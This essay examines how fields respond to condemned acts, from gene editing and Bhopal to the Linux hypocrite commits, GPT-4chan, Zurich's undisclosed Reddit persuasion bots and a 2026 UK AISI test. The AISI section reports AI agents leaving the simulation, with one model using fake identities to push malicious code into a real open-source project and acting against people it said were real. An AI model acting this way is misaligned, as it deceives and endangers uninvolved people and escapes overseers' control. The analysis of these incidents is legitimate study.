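A response to a condemned act can protect people who had no part in it, make another such act less likely, or both. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme that seems to have protected firms from the fallout of one another's accidents, but its members did not cut pollution any faster than other firms.

| Response | Does it protect uninvolved people? | Does it make another such act less likely? |
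|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Probably, if it tells outsiders which work is acceptable | Unknown, because nobody hears of the people it deterred |
| Investigation and a public account | Probably, judging by indirect evidence from retractions | Only if somebody acts on the findings |
| Self-regulation | Yes in the chemical industry, judging by share prices | Not for pollution, but perhaps for accidents |
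| Moratorium | Yes if it is narrow, but a broad one can harm them | Only among people who respect it |
| A way to report planned acts | Untested | Plausibly, since some informal warnings have worked |

### Condemnation

Someone with no training in biology could hardly have known in November 2018 whether implanting edited embryos was normal practice. The public learned from other scientists' denunciations of He Jiankui that nearly the whole profession opposed it. Those denunciations may be one reason research on treatments for patients kept growing, but this is hard to test because there is no similar scandal in which colleagues stayed silent.

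Greely also wanted condemnation to deter imitators. He Jiankui had gambled on becoming a hero, so Greely wanted ambitious scientists to believe that such an experiment would end their careers. Greely hoped colleagues would shun He Jiankui but left that decision to their consciences, because he feared that collective ostracism could turn into McCarthyism. It is hard to tell whether such deterrence works. Martin Cline's career never recovered from his unapproved gene therapy trials in 1980, and He Jiankui went ahead anyway. But that is only one case, and others may have quietly dropped similar plans.

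Greely thought the organisers of the 2018 Hong Kong summit had condemned the experiment but left out an important condition. The organisers of an earlier summit, in 2015, had said that nobody should edit embryos for reproduction without broad agreement in society. In their statement, the Hong Kong organisers asked for a pathway to clinical trials without mentioning such agreement. Readers could easily have concluded that scientists objected to He Jiankui's timing and meant to decide the rest themselves.

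Condemnation can also stop people from asking how the act became possible. Chen and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie, who argued that blaming He Jiankui alone ignores the responsibility of his university and other authorities. Chinese universities had to report every year on how they turned research into economic growth. Some ethics committees were mainly a formality or gave in to official pressure. In 2017, state television celebrated He Jiankui for a gene-sequencing machine that supposedly outperformed Western ones.

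These conditions don't excuse him, since thousands of Chinese scientists worked under them without implanting an edited embryo. But the conditions would have remained even if every colleague had shunned him for life. The later death in Shanghai suggests that Nie was right to look beyond one man. Condemnation is most useful when critics explain which rule the offender broke and leave open who else was responsible.

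### Investigation and a public account

When outsiders don't know what went wrong, they can't tell which other work has the same fault. The retraction study by Azoulay, Furman and colleagues offers indirect evidence that a clear answer helps. Papers on similar topics seem to have lost citations when it was unclear whether an error was deliberate, but not after an honest mistake. An investigation that shows an error was honest might therefore protect related papers from losing citations. However, the cases investigators can resolve may differ in other ways from those they can't.

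The psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber suggested that publicly explaining a failure might help by making the system less mysterious. A train crash that kills many people causes little wider alarm, because people understand trains. But a small incident in a poorly understood system, such as a laboratory that combines DNA from different organisms, can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

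Delay also does harm. If the girl's death in Shanghai had become public immediately, other teams using similar viruses could have learned from it more than a year earlier, and families considering such trials could have asked better questions.

An honest investigation sometimes rightly spreads the blame beyond the culprit. After the Shanghai task force described how the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial, outsiders had good reason to ask about committees at other hospitals. The inquiry into He Jiankui placed the blame more narrowly. According to the state news agency's summary, he had secretly organised a team and deliberately evaded supervision. As far as anyone knows, this was true, but the investigators worked for the province and the city, and local governments had been among his supporters. Investigators who don't answer to the culprit's backers are more likely to examine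 what those backers did.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The chemical industry's response is unusually informative because researchers have measured both how companies behaved afterwards and how far the blame spread. The comparison is imperfect because the chemical industry is not a research field and the leak was an accident rather than a planned experiment.

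The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

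The codes prescribed procedures rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a scheme to save office paper could have met this requirement. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often restricts how rival companies may punish one another.

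King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and then calculated for each plant

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type.

A firm counted as improving if the average of this figure across its plants fell from one year to the next. The adjustment matters because a large plant making synthetic fibres will pollute more than a small one making industrial gases, however well its managers run it.

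Members of the programme started out dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and they did not improve faster. In the simpler models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but this estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 members continued to improve at about their old pace while non-members sped up, perhaps because the programme drew attention to the firms outside it.

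Later research on pollution was no more encouraging. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for firms choosing whether to join the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across all the plants they studied was falling by about 4% a year.

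The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from about 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Companies may have put more effort into preventing accidents because an explosion is harder to hide than a slow release of chemicals and injures their own workers.

King and Lenox thought that outside inspection might help the programme achieve its aims, and from 2005 members had to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. One possible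 reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures even if those procedures achieve little.

Inspectors may also need powerful backing. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists two features of effective programmes: impartial checks, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The American nuclear industry had both after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its new institute inspected members' plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its task was also easier, because it had fewer companies to oversee and they competed less with each other.

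### Protecting a reputation or changing conduct

Responsible Care did little about pollution, but it may have limited the spread of blame. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. For each, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations departed over five days from what the wider stock market would have predicted.

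Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the fall was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether investors had stopped thinking about Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change. The falls shrank mainly when the accident was at a member firm, and non-members benefited as much as members, so members were in effect paying to protect the whole industry from their own accidents.

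Barnett and King think communication was responsible. Members opened their plants for thousands of tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond when something went wrong. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, though he still expected accidents. But Barnett and King observed share prices, not what companies told people or whether anybody believed it. Investors may also have had good reason to worry less, if members really were having fewer accidents.

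These findings suggest that a calmer public is poor evidence that a reform has worked. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen. If fishermen take too many fish, they lose their livelihood whatever anyone thinks of them. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through other people's reactions, so its trade association can protect it by changing those reactions without reducing the pollution. A shared badge can make this easier, because careless firms that display it look the same as careful ones.

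This kind of outreach would be worthwhile if the laboratories that weren't involved in the scandal really are safe, because it would spare them undeserved blame. If they are unsafe, it would remove outside pressure that might have made them safer. A field that adopts a code after a scandal should therefore publish results that outsiders can check, such as the number of injuries or of experiments done without approval. The number of laboratories that have signed the code is weak evidence of how safe they are.

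### Moratoria and the Asilomar meeting

The best-known moratorium in biology began before anyone was harmed. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, into bacteria that might infect people. Scientists appear to have complied.

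In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 NIH turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

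| Moratorium | Scope | How it was to end | Effect on other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two kinds of experiment | A meeting early the next year | Small during the pause, though the later precautions delayed some projects |
| Bird flu, 2012–2013 | Work on the spread of H5N1 between mammals | After 60 days, later extended until some countries had met conditions | Small |
| American funding pause, 2014–2017 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | When the government had a new policy, with no fixed date | Stopped some low-risk influenza research |
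| Heritable editing, proposed in 2019 | Births from edited embryos | After a fixed period, country by country, with public agreement | Exempted laboratory research and treatments for patients |

The pauses that did little damage to other work covered acts that a researcher could easily recognise. The 2014 pause depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, so officials had to guess, and they sometimes guessed too broadly. It also lasted three years, partly because the new policy had no deadline, whereas Berg's group had given itself both a deadline and a task.

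A deadline is less suitable when nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve. Greely argues that scientists had already effectively imposed a moratorium on heritable editing by repeatedly saying that nobody should attempt it until certain conditions were met. He compares this to Asilomar's consensus statement and considers the later demands for a formal "moratorium" partly political theatre. The drawback of relying on conditions is that somebody has to decide when they have been met, and the scientists most eager to proceed may be the first to say they have.

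Asilomar probably achieved less than its fame suggests. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared, so the absence of a disaster does not show that the precautions prevented one. The meeting also failed to satisfy the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Congress later considered several bills to regulate the field but passed none. The organisers had kept two subjects off the agenda: biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, which He Jiankui later carried out. Most of the people who made the decisions were scientists who wanted the research to continue, and critics complained that they were making public policy among themselves.

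Circumstances also helped, because only a small number of laboratories could do the work, public money paid for most of it, and few companies were yet involved. Even so, the rules did not stop Cline, whose unapproved trials used recombinant DNA. NIH found that he had broken its guidelines on recombinant DNA as well as those that protect research subjects.

Asilomar was useful despite these criticisms. Scientists agreed on precautions within a year, most research could continue, and NIH could enforce the rules through its grants and relax them as evidence came in. Virologists would have been better off with a similar arrangement in 2014. But Asilomar is a poor guide to repairing a field's standing after a scandal, because in 1975 there was no culprit for the public to associate with the rest of the field.

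### Reporting a planned act

A private warning helped start the debate over recombinant DNA. In 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard that Berg's laboratory planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. He Jiankui's confidants say they also discouraged him, but he ignored them. A worried colleague needs somebody else to tell when the person planning the act won't listen.

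Matthew Porteus of Stanford, one of those confidants, has said he thought about telling someone but did not know where to go. Soon after the scandal, the presidents of three national academies called for an international mechanism for raising such concerns. Greely largely agreed but saw practical problems. A rule would have to specify whether scientists must report only illegal plans or unethical ones too, and how sure they must be. Jealous rivals and disgruntled employees would send complaints, and somebody would have to sort through them. He suggested protecting people who report in good faith from lawsuits.

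Chen and colleagues asked whether the confidants had a duty to speak up. Most people accept that you should prevent serious harm if doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a lot. Chen and colleagues therefore based the duty on professional codes, which oblige scientists to report misconduct even when doing so harms them somewhat. They acknowledged that routinely disclosing private correspondence could discourage honest discussion, but thought that a plan to implant edited embryos was serious enough to override confidentiality. The experiment ended as soon as it became public, so reporting the first pregnancy in time might have prevented the second.

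In December 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed an 18-member committee, which spent two years on the governance of genome editing and published its advice in July 2021. WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021) makes recommendations in nine areas, including registries of research and ways to deal with illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe work. The Conversation's *WHO guidelines on human genome editing* explains that an ethics committee should approve every clinical trial that uses the technology, and that a central registry should then list the trial. UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reported that WHO would bring people together to develop an accessible, confidential way to report suspicious work.

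The registry exists, but it originated in 2019, before the recommendations. According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, it is in a pilot phase and collects records of clinical trials, on both body cells and embryos, from existing national and regional registries. The second phase, which has not begun, would add laboratory research on embryos even where nobody plans a pregnancy. WHO does not seem to have announced that the confidential reporting channel is open.

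A registry helps honest researchers, funders and patients see what others are doing, and it makes an unregistered trial look suspicious, but it can't reveal a trial that somebody wants to hide. He Jiankui registered his trial only shortly before he announced the births. Clinics that sell unproven stem-cell treatments have listed them in trial registries to make them look respectable. The WHO committee recognised that publicity would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists.

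Informal warnings may have had some success. Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) cites Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist on the committee, as saying that researchers planning experiments in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey had come under pressure not to proceed. It is unclear how close any of the experiments was to starting, or whether the pressure stopped them. Still, these cases are the nearest thing to evidence that colleagues can prevent a condemned act once they know about it.

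A formal channel would work only if the people who receive a report are able and willing to act on it. WHO can advise governments, but it can't close a laboratory. Local officials in Shanghai had power over the hospital where the girl died, but their only known sanction before journalists reported the case was a modest fine.

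## What followed condemned experiments in computing and AI research?

Anyone can experiment on strangers over the internet without a hospital or secure laboratory, and often without a regulator's permission. Researchers experimented on software developers in 2020 and on users of two online forums in 2022 and 2024–2025, each time without asking them. In July 2026 an AI model acted against strangers during a British government safety test, which the testers had not intended. The first case led to a ban on an entire university, but none of the cases visibly set back a whole field.

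| Act | Who objected | Sanction | Harm to uninvolved researchers | Lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota researchers send flawed code to Linux, 2020 | Linux maintainers, security researchers | Ban on the university; authors withdrew their paper | Maintainers refused or re-examined honest work | Linux guidelines require developers' agreement |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hundreds of AI researchers | Hosting site blocked downloads | None visible | None clearly due to the act |
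| Zurich researchers' bots on Reddit, 2024–2025 | Moderators, Reddit, research ethicists | Formal warning; authors did not publish | None measured | University promised stricter review |
| AI model's actions in a British test, 2026 | Anthropic criticised its own model; no general condemnation of the institute | None known | None shown | The institute's own new controls |

### The flawed patches sent to Linux

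Linux is a free operating system that runs most web servers and, inside Android, most phones. Thousands of volunteers and company employees write its core program, the kernel. A contributor emails a proposed change, called a patch, and the maintainer of that part of the code accepts or refuses it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could slip a security flaw past the maintainers. In August 2020 they sent patches that appeared to fix a small fault but would have helped create a worse one, and called them "hypocrite commits". They sent five patches in all, from two accounts under false names, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

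Wu and Lu said they had made sure that nobody merged a flawed patch. The Linux Foundation's advisory board later found that no deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel (TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). But the maintainers had spent time reviewing flawed patches without having agreed to it. The university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects. This was a mistake, because the study tested whether someone could fool the people who review code.

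Security researchers criticised the project when they first heard of it in late 2020, but the ban came only after a second project. This one was meant to find bugs automatically (Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*). In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, saw strange patches from it and suspected another experiment on his colleagues. He banned the entire University of Minnesota from contributing (Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*) and began removing its earlier work, which included nearly 400 bug fixes submitted since 2018 (HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*).

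*A statement on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021) reported that by 22 April the advisory board had said the vast majority of these fixes seemed to have been submitted in good faith, and maintainers soon stopped removing most of them. The standard note attached to the removals had nevertheless described patches from the university's addresses as submitted in "bad faith". In a kernel mailing list exchange that Machek (2021) continued, Kees Cook of the advisory board agreed that the wording should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes. The board's full review found 39 patches that still needed correcting, so honest mistakes had left more faults in the kernel than the experiment had.

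The ban became conditional. The Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose every flawed patch and withdraw their paper, and they did both. They apologised on 24 April, according to the timeline in University of Minnesota's *Linux incident*, and their department later called the project "inappropriately designed" (University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021)). The Linux Technical Advisory Board recommended next steps, including an internal review of patches and a guide to good practice for researchers (LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*). In early 2022, Kroah-Hartman was still refusing patches from the university's addresses.

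The guide became part of the kernel's official documentation in 2022. Under it, research on the code and on public records is welcome, but researchers must tell developers and get their agreement before experimenting on them. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, also introduced ethics reviews for later submissions. Both rules address what Wu and Lu did and place little burden on anyone else.

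The kernel maintainers' ban was much less precise. They are about as expert an audience as one could find, yet they sorted contributors by email address, whereas the hedge funds that studied software firms after accounting scandals had told innocent companies from guilty ones. The maintainers' problem was time, since it can take hours to establish that an odd patch is harmless and only seconds to refuse it. Once volunteers had done the checking, the maintainers kept the good patches, which suggests that they had been cautious rather than vindictive. The ban would not have stopped the original experiment, because the false accounts did not use university addresses. But it did make the university act. The department suspended the research within about a day, after months of criticism from security researchers had failed to stop the group.

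### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher has a doctorate in machine learning from ETH Zurich and a large audience for his videos about AI research, so outsiders would readily consider him an insider. In 2022 he took GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from one board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The board is notorious for racist abuse. He then let bots running the model post there without telling other users. By his own count, they wrote about 15,000 posts in one day and more than 30,000 in total. In June he published a video about the bots and put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models.

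Critics objected to both the posting and the release. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who studies medical AI in Adelaide, said that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Other researchers worried that anyone could now download a ready-made tool for generating abuse. Hugging Face restricted access and then blocked downloads, but more than a thousand people already had a copy. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised an open letter condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers signed it. The signatories accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but said that Kilcher's bots served no such purpose.

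Kilcher replied that the board was already full of such abuse and that his critics could not point to anyone he had harmed. He may have been right about the board's regulars, who had chosen to read it. But his reply does not address the worry about what a thousand strangers might do with the model elsewhere, and people can reasonably object to being deceived in an experiment even if it does not harm them.

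The case only roughly fits the definition of a condemned act, because the hundreds of people who signed were a small part of a very large field and Kilcher had defenders. Few prominent researchers, however, argued that the posting was good practice. No employer or university is known to have punished him.

There is no sign that GPT-4chan harmed other people working on language models. Any harm would be hard to detect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later, and money and recruits then poured into the field. The letter's organisers wanted the field to agree on norms for releasing models. Companies did later write release policies, but by then they had lawsuits, regulators and millions of users to consider, so the policies cannot be credited to GPT-4chan.

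### The persuasion experiment on Reddit

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Its rules forbid undisclosed comments by AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich deliberately broke this rule to measure how well language models persuade people in real arguments. Their bots posted more than 1,700 comments. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, and the bot tailored its argument to those guesses. Some bots posed as people with invented personal histories, including a rape victim and a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

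The forum's moderators learned of this only when the researchers wrote to them after collecting the data. The moderators told members on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the experiment one of the worst violations she had seen. Reddit banned the bots' accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company would make formal legal demands.

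A university ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. It told the researchers that the project would be exceptionally challenging, and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers did neither. The committee could give only non-binding advice and, unlike the hospital committee in Shanghai, could not have rejected the plan.

At first the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The researchers dropped their plans to publish only after the public outcry. The university also promised stricter reviews, including agreement with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

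The researchers had a serious argument for secrecy, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may respond differently, and propagandists will not announce their bots. However, the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on saved posts from the same forum without releasing bots on it. Such a test cannot show whether a stranger would really change their mind, but it could have answered part of the question without deceiving anybody. The Zurich team's draft reported that its bots changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. Because the team never published the full study, other researchers have had little chance to check that figure.

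Research on AI persuasion continued. In July 2025 a team that included researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute reported experiments with almost 77,000 people who had agreed to take part. That work must have begun before the scandal, so it doesn't show whether later projects suffered, but funders and colleagues evidently did not reject the whole subject. Researchers who study Reddit may have more reason to worry, since the company could respond by cutting off access to its data. But Reddit had already restricted that access in 2023, mainly for commercial reasons, and nobody has measured whether the Zurich affair made access harder.

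### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models to find out what harm they could do. In July 2026, while comparing two simulated computer networks, it asked AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models. In 10 of those attempts, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

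In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The effort lasted 34 hours, and neither the project nor the people Mythos 5 approached were connected with the test, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. As in the Minnesota experiment, people who had not agreed to take part had to deal with bad code from false accounts, and human review stopped it.

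AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and shut down the evaluation within about an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, a far shorter delay than in the Shanghai case. AISI also worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

#### Did other researchers condemn it?

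Other researchers do not seem to have widely condemned AISI. Anthropic criticised its own model, calling its behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026)). In its first statement, the company asked for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). The Record reported that this and similar incidents had rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability and disclosure. But no open letter like the one against GPT-4chan seems to have followed, and no platform or funder is known to have punished the institute.

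The event therefore does not count as a condemned act. One reason is probably that nobody at AISI had planned to deceive a stranger. Another is that AISI's settings were common practice, so other testers could hardly condemn them without criticising themselves. Prompt disclosure must have helped too, though a single case is not enough to tell how much.

AISI lost some access to new models that autumn, but American policy explains this better than a loss of confidence in AISI after the incident. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in early September without giving it to AISI first. Later that month the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a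 Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Neither article connects these events with the July test. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, and the American government had already restricted exports of the model's previous generation that summer. AISI also tested OpenAI's new Astra model in early September, a month after the disclosure.

#### What the institute changed

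AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before it would resume them. Agents now get internet access only where testers can justify it, and with tighter limits. Software monitors each test and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. Testers also check that a task can be solved by the intended route, and design the test on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. By 1 October most testing could restart (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). AISI staff lost about two months on some projects. But unlike the American pause on virus research in 2014, AISI's pause covered a clearly defined kind of work and had conditions for ending.

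These are one institute's rules, and other testers don't have to follow them. AISI also said it would work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. Anthropic announced its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Who was responsible for what the model did?

In the three earlier cases, people deliberately deceived strangers. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic told Mythos 5 to invent identities, but several human decisions made the affair possible, so it was not simply an accident or the machine's fault.

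AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had no system for monitoring the tests live. In some runs, its instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. AISI admits that it had judged the risks of internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

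AISI's reason for these choices was that criminals have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. The public also benefits if a government finds this out first. Virologists defended the bird-flu experiments in a similar way, and the same objection applies, that everyone shares the benefit while the risk falls on a few people who were never asked. AISI could also have reduced the risk fairly easily, since it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

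The settings do not explain everything, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). This difference is suggestive, but it is not a fair comparison of the two models. The conditions may have differed, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

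The model might be excused if it thought the strangers were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The excuse is therefore weak. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed it too, so correcting one company's model would not make a careless test safe.

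Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in 2026, in tests built by an outside partner. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). The models had been given a false reason to think their targets were unreal, and the people running the tests did not know about the connection. AISI, by contrast, knew about the connection in its own test because it had made it. AISI is therefore more responsible for exposing strangers than a tester who had taken reasonable care to prevent any connection, although failing to check for one can also be negligent.

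Neither AISI nor Anthropic can reduce its own responsibility by pointing to the other. If a car's brakes fail during a test on a public road, the manufacturer is responsible for the brakes and the testers for choosing the road. AISI similarly owed the maintainer a test that could not reach them, whatever the model was like. AISI (2026) accepts this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, stating that test environments must prevent harm even when models misbehave. Anthropic is responsible for how its model tends to act, particularly because it sells Mythos 5 to organisations that may also give it internet access. Testing is meant to find such faults, so a bad result does not by itself prove that the developer was negligent, but leaving the fault uncorrected would be negligent.

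It is not yet clear how far Anthropic has corrected it. Newer models did much less of this in both organisations' tests. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. If they did, good test results are weak evidence that a model will respect strangers in ordinary use.

AISI and Anthropic have the same obligations whether or not Mythos 5 itself deserves blame. Calling the model dishonest describes a fault that people must fix. Judgement of the two organisations should, however, take account of what they could have foreseen. Anthropic disclosed the first of its own incidents on 30 July, two days after AISI had stopped its test, too late for AISI to learn from it. A tester who now gives a similar agent open internet access without watching it has been warned by both AISI's test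 and Anthropic's disclosure, and would deserve a harsher judgement than AISI received.

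## What did the FTX fraud do to AI safety research?

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 damaged AI safety research more than the AI Security Institute's test did, because the field lost one of its largest donors within days. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. He received a 25-year prison sentence (Kharif, 2024). He was also the most famous donor in effective altruism, the movement that had built up much of AI safety research.

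### Was Bankman-Fried an insider?

Effective altruists try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some give to health charities in poor countries or campaign for farm animals. Others are longtermists, who put great weight on people who may live in the distant future and so want to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or uncontrollable AI. In the 2010s few universities took the danger from advanced AI seriously, and effective altruists paid for much of the early research. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The movement also supplied recruits, partly through 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity.

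Bankman-Fried went into finance to give his earnings away, and effective altruists held him up as proof that this could work. Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, advised his philanthropic FTX Future Fund (Fortune (2022)). Bankman-Fried was therefore an insider of effective altruism, but he was an insider of AI safety only through his money. He had no training or post in the field, and the public knew him for cryptocurrency.

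Sam Bankman-Fried's crime had no bearing on whether any AI safety paper was right, so nobody had a scientific reason to abandon a line of research. It might still have revealed something about the effective altruism movement's leaders, who had vouched for him, or about its ideas. People who judge actions by their consequences could be tempted to excuse a fraud that pays for good causes. Open Philanthropy rejected that reasoning outright in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. Besides stigma, new rules and self-restraint, the field faced a loss of funding, because Bankman-Fried had been paying for other people's work. This simpler harm hardly arose in gene editing or virology.

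### What the Future Fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It reported making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million, because many of the grants were small. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a tally of grant databases, puts the fund's spending on AI safety at about $32 million by August.

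Much of this money went to newcomers. The fund gave more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It paid for a nine-week summer course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students, and made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students, mostly for work on AI safety. Larger sums included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. Approval within 24 hours let one law graduate choose biosecurity over a law firm. Such fast approvals also led people to plan careers around a fund less than a year old.

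The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022. They said the fund would be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Nobody seems to have published a full list of the failed grants, so the loss to AI safety is uncertain. Universities were also exposed, and the ABI, an American institute for bankruptcy professionals, counted at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each.

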